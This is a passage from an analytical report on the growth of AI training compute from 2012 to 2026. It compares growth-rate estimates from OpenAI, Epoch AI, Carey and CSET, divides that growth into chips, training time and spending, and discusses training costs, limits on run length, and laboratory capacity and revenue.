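| OpenAI | 15 well-known results | 2012–2017 | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | OpenAI's, plus seven later models | 2018–2020 | under 1.4x | over 24 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 91 milestone models | 2012–2022 | 4.3x | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.2x | 10.7 months |
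| Epoch AI | All notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at any time | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5x | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0x | 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

The ten largest models offer the best test of whether OpenAI's trend slowed. Epoch AI fitted them with both a single straight line and lines that could bend or jump at some date, then repeated the comparison on 1,000 resamples of the data. The lines with a break fit better every time, whether or not the two Go programs were included. The break falls between late 2016 and mid-2019, so growth at the frontier almost certainly slowed around 2018. The new rate is less certain, ranging from 3.3x to 4.8x a year depending on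 whether the Go programs are included and whether the line may jump as well as bend.

Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that developers had been catching up with the available hardware, and that beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Language models seem to have followed a similar pattern. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024, which Epoch AI attributes to their starting well below the largest models in other fields. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about 5x a year around mid-2020, about when they caught up with the frontier. OpenAI's trend probably looked more durable than it was because its data came from a period of catching up.

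Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of all its results and as a starting point for forecasts. Compute use at individual companies had grown at roughly similar rates, about 5x a year for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7x for Meta, but these figures are rough. For OpenAI's five main GPT models alone, Epoch AI estimated 10.9x a year, with a 90% interval from 4x to 63x. Growth rates based on so few models from one company are very uncertain, which is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the precise slope of OpenAI's 15 points.

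### Testing the rate on later models

To test its summary, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and calculated how much compute the largest models should have used when GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra came out. The table adds xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's 2018 rate for comparison.

| Model | Estimated training compute, FLOP | At 4x a year from GPT-3 | At 5x a year from GPT-3 | At a 3.4-month doubling from GPT-3 |
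|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^28 |

All three models fall between the figures for 4x and 5x. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are weak evidence, because they were already in the data when Epoch AI chose its range. Grok 4 is a fairer test, since xAI released it 14 months after the data ended. This test still depends on Epoch AI's own estimate of Grok 4's compute, but Grok 4 would still be close to the range if that estimate were off by a factor of two.

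This forecast would have been harder to make in 2020. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI finds growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Over the five years to Grok 4, these rates give about 1 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP, a 50-fold difference. The true value lies between them, but the range is too wide to have been much help in planning a data centre. The 4x to 5x range succeeded in large part because it was based on four more years of data.

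In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Compute among the five largest models rose about 10,000-fold over that period. The compute of the single largest run grew a little more slowly, by 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. This is probably because GPT-3 used about three times as much compute in early 2020 as its nearest rival, Google's Meena, so a line through the top five starts lower and rises faster. Grok 4 remains the largest run with a public estimate, so the recent end of the trend is uncertain.

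Growth at 5x a year multiplies compute by about 3,000 in five years, some 65 times less than OpenAI's original rate would.

### Carey's limit on what anyone could pay

Earlier forecasts of the slowdown can now be tested. Two months after OpenAI published its trend, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford to follow it. He used the cost of the largest experiment so far, the rate at which costs were rising, and the most that anyone would spend.

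He put the first at $10 million, a rough estimate of the cost of AlphaGo Zero that included preliminary experiments. OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months meant that compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, and he assumed that the price of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Together, these rates imply that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The range is narrow because even the faster fall in prices would offset only a quarter of the growth in compute.

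Carey set two upper limits on spending. A technology company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the same share it spent at the peak of the Manhattan Project. Spending would take about 3.7 to 4.6 years to rise 2,000-fold from $10 million to $20 billion, and five to six years to reach $200 billion. If new hardware made compute another 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. He concluded that the trend could continue for at most 3.5 to 10 years.

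He called these figures upper bounds on how long the trend could last. *On AI and Compute* updated the forecast in March 2019, estimating that companies could sustain the trend for about two and a half more years. It had no good data on models after AlphaGo Zero, and raised the possibility that growth had already fallen behind the trend.

Compute use had probably fallen behind the trend. On Carey's lower estimate, the trend would have reached a company's spending limit in about March 2022, with an experiment of 13 million petaflop/s-days, or 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Google's PaLM, the largest model in Epoch AI's data from around that time, used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 450 times less. Even Grok 4, three years later, used only about half the compute the trend predicted for 2022.

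Carey was right that the trend could not last, but developers fell behind it before their spending came near his limits. The computation for GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million, less than Carey's figure for the whole AlphaGo Zero experiment and thousands of times less than $20 billion. His limits give the latest date the trend could have ended, but they don't explain why it ended several years earlier.

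Carey also recorded an opposing prediction. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for another five years using only proven hardware. That would have meant roughly 200,000-fold growth by mid-2023, but the actual increase was far smaller. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 140 times as much compute as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero. If Epoch AI's lower figure for AlphaGo Zero is correct, and the translation system held the record instead, the increase was about 3,000-fold.

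### CSET's line and the size of the US economy

In January 2022 Lohn and Musser made a similar calculation with three more years of evidence. They priced compute at Google's public rate for renting its TPU v3 chips and assumed that the chips always ran at full speed. On those assumptions, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450. Their trend line reached just over one million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, so training a model on the line would have cost more than $450 million.

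They extended the trend line and compared the projected cost of a single training run with the costs of famous scientific projects. A run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, by October 2022. It would exceed the cost of the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, in May 2023, and the Apollo programme's yearly share of GDP in October 2024. In June 2026 it would cost more than the entire US GDP.

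Cheaper chips would not have delayed the date by much. It would move from June to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Even at the faster rate, the cost of a run would still double about every four months, because the compute used doubles every 3.4 months.

The supply of chips set an even earlier limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year and used each for three years. By December 2025, a model on the trend line would have needed all of those chips for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed this by only 12 months.

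Lohn and Musser used the absurd result that a model would cost the whole of US GDP to argue that the trend line had to break within two to three years at the latest, and they suspected that it already had. GPT-3 was below the line. Another estimate put a trillion-parameter model at 42,000 petaflop/s-days, which would have been about a year behind the line if the model had appeared in October 2021.

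The gap at the end of 2021 was larger than they realised. The trend line had reached one million petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while the largest model that Epoch AI now lists for 2021, Google's FLAN, took an estimated 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The line was therefore more than 40 times too high. Lohn later analysed Epoch AI's data and dated the slowdown to around 2017.

By July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, 42 months had passed since the end of 2021. At one doubling every 3.4 months, that is 12.4 doublings, or growth of about 5,200-fold:

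8.6 × 10^25 FLOP × 5,200 ≈ 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP

This is about 900 times Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. At CSET's price for compute, a model on the line would have cost over $2 trillion. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were 30 times too low, the line would still be 30 times too high. The line is also cautious, since one drawn at the same rate from OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero would have been roughly 50 times higher still.

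### The turn away from scaling that did not come

CSET was therefore right that growth at the 3.4-month rate would end, but its forecast of what would follow has been less accurate. Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, and progress to come to depend on better algorithms and on adapting models to particular uses "rather than massive increases in compute usage". They advised policymakers to focus more on training and attracting researchers, and less on outspending rivals on compute.

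One reason was that the number of operations a dollar bought in the cloud had barely increased since 2017. Chips were also in short supply. Models had become too large for a single processor, so developers had to spread each one across hundreds of GPUs and pass results between them without congestion. Lohn and Musser thought this was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and some experts doubted that developers could split transformers across many more chips.

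They also saw signs that priorities were changing. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, on just 16 TPUs for a few weeks. They suggested that OpenAI, which had not yet released GPT-4, had turned from building a larger model to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, which writes computer code.

GPT-4 came out 14 months later with about 65 times GPT-3's training compute. Lohn and Musser had estimated that a successor 100 times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. GPT-4 took about 230,000 petaflop/s-days, roughly half as much. Their estimate of the compute for the next model was fairly close, but OpenAI built it sooner than they expected.

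Developers increased training compute about 250-fold between FLAN in September 2021 and Grok 4 in July 2025, or 4.2x a year, the same rate Epoch AI found for frontier models from 2018 to 2024. Growth had already slowed when CSET published its report, and it did not slow further in the next three and a half years. It was a mistake to treat the end of an unusually fast trend as a sign that scaling was coming to an end, because developers could still spend much more.

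Spending rose more slowly than the roughly 5x to 8x a year that Carey's assumptions implied. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates that costs grew about 3.2x a year for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, and Epoch AI's latest figure is 3.5x a year.

The argument from cost also applies to this slower growth, but with a later date. If the cost of the largest run rose 3.5x a year from GPT-3's $4.6 million, it would pass US GDP in the early 2030s. A fivefold error in the starting cost would shift that date by little more than a year.

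## Better chips or bigger budgets: dividing the growth of training compute, 2012 to 2025

OpenAI's 2018 appendix gives enough detail about two training runs to estimate how much of the growth in compute between them came from better chips and how much from bigger budgets. In 2012, AlexNet ran on 2 GPUs for five or six days. Xception, an image-recognition network that Google published in October 2016, ran on 60 GPUs for 30 days and used about 880 times as much compute.

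| | AlexNet | Xception | Factor | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 2 | 60 | 30x | 4.9 | 50% |
| Peak speed per GPU, teraflop/s | 1.58 | 8.5 | 5.4x | 2.4 | 25% |
| Training time, days | 5.5 | 30 | 5.5x | 2.4 | 25% |
| Compute, petaflop/s-days | 0.0057 | 5.0 | 880x | 9.8 | 100% |

If Google had trained Xception on two of the newer GPUs for 5.5 days, compute would have risen only 5.4-fold. The remaining factor of about 160 came from using more GPUs and running them for longer. Xception is a more typical example than Neural Architecture Search, which used 800 GPUs.

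The comparison can't show whether utilisation improved, because OpenAI assumed 33% for both runs. The result also depends on what counts as one GPU. Each K80 card used to train Xception has two processors, and counting processors instead of cards would raise the share of the growth attributed to the number of chips to 60% and lower the share attributed to chip speed to 15%.

### Frontier models since 2018

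Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth since 2018 uses 63 models, each among the ten largest by training compute at release. The intervals in the table come from fitting the trends to 500 resamples of the data.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | 27% |

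Faster chips therefore account for about a quarter of the growth, as they did between AlexNet and Xception. At 1.41x a year, chips become about 11 times faster over seven years, whereas training compute grew more than 20,000-fold. It is less certain which of the other two factors contributed more, because their intervals overlap. Among the five largest models at any time, the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth, so extra chips seem to have mattered most for the largest runs.

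Chip speed here means peak speed in the number format the developer used for training, so a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers counts as an increase in speed. When Epoch AI did not know the format, it usually assumed 16-bit numbers on tensor cores if the chip had them. Starting the series in 2017 raises the growth in speed from 1.4x to 1.6x a year, probably because the series then includes more of the switch to 16-bit numbers. Both rates are well below the yearly doubling of Huang's Law, which also counts shorter formats that few developers had yet used for training.

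Multiplying the annual growth in chips per training run by the annual growth in speed per chip gives growth of 2.4x a year in the hardware's combined peak speed. Epoch AI finds a similar rate for leading AI supercomputers, whose performance has grown 2.5x a year since 2019.

Growth in the number of chips is harder to check against individual runs, because the result depends on which run is the starting point. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares the 800 GPUs of Neural Architecture Search with the 16,384 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, which implies growth of about 1.5x a year. Starting from Xception's 60 GPUs would give 2.1x.

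If the slight rise in utilisation had been counted as a fourth factor, it would have accounted for only 7% of the growth, with a 90% interval from 0% to 12%.

### What the largest runs cost

Counting chips does not show how much more developers paid. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost of 41 frontier models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They charged each run for the value its hardware lost during training, then added the cost of electricity. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear, which leads to this approximation:

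hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The value per chip includes its share of the servers and the network, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 new chips at $30,000 each, including servers and network, and trains a model on them for 100 days. The hardware costs $300 million, but the run uses up only about $26 million of its value. Renting the same chips at $2 an hour would cost $48 million.

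Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Costs based on rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5x a year, as did the full purchase price of the hardware. For GPT-4, they estimated $40 million for the run and $800 million to buy the hardware.

The estimated growth rate of training costs is more reliable than the cost estimates for individual models, which could be wrong by a factor of three or four even for models trained on GPUs. One of the few available checks suggests that some estimates are too low. The estimate for OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, is $0.7 million, but the figure based on its developers' logbook is about $2 million.

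AI chips made up 44% of the average cost of a final run. The rest of the servers accounted for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and electricity for 9%.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the total development cost of four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), including experiments and research staff pay. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, staff 29% to 49% and energy 2% to 6%. The staff figure includes employee equity, without which it falls to between 19% and 33%.

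Research staff cost developers nearly as much as computing hardware in some cases. Staff's share of development costs changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although hardware costs rose from $4 million to $90 million. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4.

### Why the estimates of spending disagree

A quicker way to estimate the growth in spending is to divide the growth in compute by the growth in price-performance. Training compute has grown about 4.5x a year, and Cottier and colleagues use a price-performance trend of 1.38x a year, which implies that spending has grown about 3.3x a year. Measured in doublings, spending accounts for about four-fifths of the growth in compute and cheaper computation for about one-fifth.

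But 3.3x is well above the 2.4x that Cottier and colleagues measured. Much of the gap arises because the 1.38x trend compares chips on 32-bit numbers, while modern training typically uses shorter, faster formats (Our World in Data, *GPU computational performance per dollar*, 2025). A dollar therefore bought more usable compute each year than the trend implies.

Shorter number formats speed up the growth in operations per dollar. In the prices that Cottier and colleagues collected, the K80 of 2014 cost $5,000. It ran at 8 teraflop/s on 32-bit numbers. The A100 of 2020 cost $15,000 and ran at 312 teraflop/s on 16-bit numbers. Operations per dollar therefore rose 13-fold in five and a half years, or about 1.6x a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* credits shorter formats with an eightfold improvement over ten years, which would raise annual growth in price-performance from 1.38x to about 1.7x.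 With price-performance growing 1.6x to 1.7x a year, spending has to grow only 2.6x to 2.8x a year to account for the growth in training compute, which is within the interval around the measured rate of spending growth.

Google's TPUs may lower the measured growth rate of costs. Google did not sell them, so Cottier and colleagues estimated that each cost about $5,000 to produce. Without the models trained on TPUs, costs grew 3.0x a year.

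Expensive early runs also flatten the cost trend. In Epoch AI's list of training costs, AlphaGo Zero cost $600,000 in 2017 and GPT-2 cost $4,000 in 2019, although GPT-2's estimated compute was three times as large. This is probably because AlphaGo Zero's cost includes its simulated games and its compute estimate does not. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the cost of large-scale systems had grown only 1.6x a year since 2015, mainly because of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master.

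| Basis for the spending figure | Compute growth per year | Spending growth per year | Spending's share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth ÷ 32-bit price-performance | 4.5x | 3.3x | 79% |
| Cottier and colleagues, all chips | 4.2x | 2.4x | 61% |
| Cottier and colleagues, without TPUs | 4.2x | 3.0x | 77% |
| Epoch AI, latest figures | 5x | 3.5x | 78% |

These shares are approximate because the compute and spending figures in each row do not always cover the same models. Comparing individual training runs gives a similar range. Google's Neural Machine Translation system cost about $200,000 in 2016, and Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025. Spending rose 2,500-fold and compute rose 76,000-fold between the two, so spending accounts for 70% of the doublings in compute. Starting instead from Xception, which cost $10,000, gives 78%.

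Grok 4 can also serve as a rough test of the growth rates, since xAI released it after the data of Cottier and colleagues ended. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, growth of 2.4x a year gives about $300 million for July 2025, and growth of 3.0x gives about $510 million. The higher rate comes closer to Grok 4's cost, but the costs are too uncertain for one model to show which rate is right.

Spending thus accounts for between three-fifths and four-fifths of the growth in compute. That share includes most of the effect of longer training, because every extra hour on a chip costs money, and part of the effect of faster chips, because developers paid more for them.

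### The limit on training time

Developers cannot lengthen training runs indefinitely. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, but argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

The argument comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. They considered a developer with a fixed budget who wants as much compute as possible by a certain date. An early start gives the chips longer to run, while a late start lets the developer buy better chips. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate g and the run lasts L years, then:

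compute by the deadline ∝ L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. In a longer run, the developer would gain more from waiting for better chips than it would lose in running time. If g is 0.28, which means that price-performance doubles every two and a half years, the best length is 3.6 years.

Better algorithms considerably shorten the limit on training time. A developer largely fixes its training method at the start, so a competitor that starts later can use a better one. The calculation therefore adds the rate of algorithmic progress to g. Epoch AI's 2025 update uses growth of 1.35x a year for price-performance and 3x a year for algorithms, which are continuous rates of 0.30 and 1.10. The limit is then 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times kept growing at their recent rate, they would reach this limit around May 2027, though the date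 could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit on the length of a training run depends mostly on algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates it at 2x to 6x a year. With price-performance unchanged, progress of 2x a year would allow runs of 12 months, and 6x a year would allow runs of less than six months.

Growing budgets are another reason to wait, unless the developer can add new chips during a run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a formula for developers who can add chips during a run but cannot change their algorithms. The formula gives a limit of 10.2 months with the growth rates they had used in 2022, and about seven months with the 2025 rates and budgets growing 2.4x a year. A nine-month limit may therefore be slightly too high.

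Developers do not seem to choose the length of their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the model on 95 past runs. The average run used a GPU that was two and a half years old, whereas developers timing their runs to get the best hardware for their money would use new chips. Developers can also keep using their chips or rent them out after a run, so buying them shortly before a deadline wastes much less than the model assumes. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that hardware and software progress were too hard to predict for this kind of planning.

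These objections undermine the model as a description of what developers do, but not necessarily as an upper limit on training time. The longest run in the post's data lasted six months. In a reply, Epoch AI conceded that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. It still expected a limit of about a year, because a model that takes longer to train will probably face competitors trained with better methods and chips. This is a plausible reason for training times to stop growing, but it does not support a limit as precise as 8.6 months.

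If training times stop growing, compute will grow more slowly unless developers add hardware faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that compute for frontier language models grew 4.8x a year from 2020. If every run had lasted one year, compute would have grown 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3x to 4.3x. Over five years, compute would grow about 2,500-fold at the first rate and about 340-fold at the second.

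To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the computing power used in each run about 1.5x faster every year. They could build larger clusters or train one model across several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. But the computing power used in frontier runs was already growing about as fast as the world's stock of Nvidia computing power, so faster growth would require a rising share of that stock.

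### What it takes to use more chips

The 40% share for extra chips reflects engineering as well as purchasing. When more chips train one model together, they can lose more time waiting for each other's results. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the network between servers makes up about 19% of a cluster's cost. In the Nvidia design they used as a reference, clusters of 4,096 GPUs or more need a third layer of switches.

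Steady utilisation is evidence of this work. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment on estimates of software progress, reports that utilisation in large training runs varied by less than a factor of two over six years, and attributes this to software improvements that mostly offset growing communication overhead. If utilisation had fallen from 40% to 10% as clusters grew, developers would have needed four times as many chips for the same compute. Epoch AI's method doesn't count this software's contribution separately, because it measures changes in utilisation and not the losses that engineers prevented.

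Large clusters also break down more often. The developers of BLOOM, an open language model, had one or two hardware failures a week on 384 A100 GPUs. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 16,384 would have 6 to 12 failures a day. Sevilla and colleagues note that when Meta trained OPT on 128 servers, it could not go more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual attention. To use a larger cluster, developers need software that saves progress, replaces faulty machines and restarts training quickly.

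Few researchers in 2012 could train one model on many GPUs. Xception later used thirty times as many chips as AlexNet, partly because of four years of work on splitting training across GPUs.

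## From single training runs to total compute, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. The following month, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5. In earlier generations, OpenAI had used far more compute for each new flagship model than for the last. A chart of its flagships' training compute, drawn by the 2018 method, would therefore slope downwards in mid-2025, although the company's total computing power more than quadrupled that year.

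In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI found that more reinforcement learning on a smaller model improved results more cheaply than another very large pre-training run, but could not expand reinforcement learning quickly enough to use as much compute as GPT-4.5 had. The evidence is indirect because OpenAI did not publish the training compute of either model. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but nobody outside OpenAI can test that forecast yet.

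Reinforcement learning is part of training, so the 2018 measure should include its compute, though outsiders can rarely estimate it. They can estimate pre-training compute with the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, but for reinforcement learning they would also need to know how many attempts the model made and how long each one was. One estimate for AlphaGo Zero may be so much lower than the other because it leaves out such attempts.

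Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, have also made training compute a poorer guide to how powerful a model is, because they often do better when they write more steps. A model that writes 10,000 tokens uses about 100 times as much compute as one of the same size that writes 100. Two developers with identical training runs could therefore get different results, depending on how much compute each has for inference.

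### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, according to press reports used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI had earlier divided a rounded total of $7 billion into about $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for inference. Less than half of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments and other research. Final runs, which are all that the 2018 measure covers, therefore cost less than $2.5 billion, or at most a little over a third of the total.

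In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on inference that year, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of reported figures.

By a rough calculation, a single training run can use only a small part of an AI company's total compute for a year. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. It estimates that OpenAI had about 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, so the average over 2025 was roughly 900,000 if growth was steady. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, that many H100s could have done about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in the year. Training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than 5% of that.

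Research compute is also becoming harder to separate from inference compute, because researchers now use AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) to write code and monitor experiments, and running those agents is inference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, and that the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. At $2 an hour, $2,400 would rent 50 H100s for a day, though OpenAI presumably pays less than its list prices to run the agents. Usage by its researchers has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

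This may help to explain why paying customers reportedly use only about 25% of Anthropic's capacity, while research and training use the rest. The Financial Times reported this in late 2026, according to *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, an article on the Swedish business news site Dagens PS. In 2025, inference accounted for 40% of Anthropic's compute spending. The two percentages may not be comparable, since one is a share of capacity and the other a share of spending, and "paying customers" excludes people who use Claude, Anthropic's model, for free.

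### The missing figures for 2026

By October 2026 there was no known public estimate of the training compute of any closed frontier model (one whose parameters are not public) released that year. In July, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run. The usual estimate that training compute grows 4x to 5x a year therefore describes the period up to about 2025, and nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether that growth continued.

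Outside reviewers have seen more than the public has. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a report on the pace of development at Anthropic. Anthropic had given METR sensitive internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a lot from the public version. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing exactly what was driving its progress would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons would also apply to training compute, so more disclosure seems unlikely unless governments require it.

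The size of the largest data centre is easier to observe than training compute, because satellites can photograph buildings. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Site capacity is a weak substitute for training compute, because one site may run many unrelated jobs and one model may train across several sites.

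### Gigawatts, dollars and H100-equivalents

OpenAI is the only leading laboratory to have published its total capacity over several years, in gigawatts of electrical power. The table shows these figures alongside Epoch AI's estimate of the chips that power could run and OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year).

| End of year | Power, gigawatts | H100-equivalents | Annualised revenue |
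|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | $6 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.74 million | over $20 billion |
| Average growth per year | 3.1x | 4.1x | about 3.2x |

Power measures how much hardware is running, even when the chip types are unknown. But newer chips do more computation per watt, so power understates the growth in compute. In Epoch AI's model, an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt supports nearly 700 of them. A GB200, from the later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. A megawatt of GB200s therefore supplies about 1,200 H100-equivalents.

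OpenAI did not disclose its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling at the time, with a delay of up to six months for installation. Over the two years, power grew 9.5-fold and H100-equivalents about 17-fold. Counted in doublings, four-fifths of the growth came from running more hardware and one-fifth from chips that do more per watt. The four-fifths share is close to the upper end of the range for spending's share of the growth in training compute.

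The estimate for the end of 2025 has a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's power figures probably cover only the computing equipment, but it gives a 10% chance that they also include cooling and other overheads. In that case, 1.9 gigawatts would support just over one million.

OpenAI's spending provides a partial check on the estimates from power. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, enough to rent about 930,000 H100s for the whole year at $2 an hour each, which is close to the average of 900,000 calculated from the power figures. Epoch AI's fuller version of the spending method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, almost the same as the power estimate, but 506,000 for the end of 2024, compared with 384,000 from power. OpenAI's computing capacity therefore grew 4.5x in 2025 by the power method and 3.2x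 by the spending method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because the spending method needs more assumptions to turn a year's bill into capacity on one day. Even so, the gap is large enough that "about 4x a year" is not a precise rate.

Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3x a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Its annual spending rose 5.8x in 2024, to $2.5 billion, but only 2.7x in 2025, to $6.8 billion. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

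The amount of compute a dollar buys changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. If a company tripled its spending and paid the higher price for every hour, it would get only about 2.3 times as many hours. Long-term contracts at older prices would reduce this effect, but outsiders seldom know their terms.

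### Whether compute drives revenue

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, compared the power figures with revenue in a January 2026 post. OpenAI had about $10 billion of annualised revenue per gigawatt at the end of each of the three years. Friar argued that revenue had tracked available compute and that more compute would have brought in customers and income sooner.

The figures are compatible with this, but they would look the same if revenue had paid for the compute, or if better models had attracted both customers and investors. Three pairs of year-end figures are not enough to tell which came first. Only about half of OpenAI's compute served users in 2025, and most of the rest was used to develop models that would earn money later. OpenAI also needs investors to finance its data centres, so it benefits if they believe that computing capacity generates revenue.

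Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its capacity. It ended 2025 with annualised revenue of $9 billion and about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, or $6.4 billion per gigawatt. By the end of July 2026, its revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Some analysts expected Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts by the end of the year. Even if it had already had six in July, its revenue per gigawatt would have been nearly $11 billion, 1.7 times the earlier figure. Evidently, customers were paying more for each unit of capacity, or Anthropic was using its capacity more efficiently.

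The timing suggests that revenue and compute affect each other. After Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, the company agreed in April to large expansions with Amazon and Google. Its compute spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. But in November 2025, with annualised revenue still below $9 billion, Anthropic had already planned $50 billion of infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Its income at the time could not have justified a plan of that size, so it must have been relying on expected revenue.

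Most likely, expected revenue determines how much capacity a laboratory orders, and the capacity that has arrived then limits how much it can sell. If so, Friar is right about the short run, when a laboratory with more demand than its chips can serve cannot quickly get more chips, but over several years the willingness of customers and investors to pay matters more. A chart of gigawatts against revenue does not separate the effects of supply and demand, a problem that also arises with training compute.

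### Most AI compute is outside the leading laboratories

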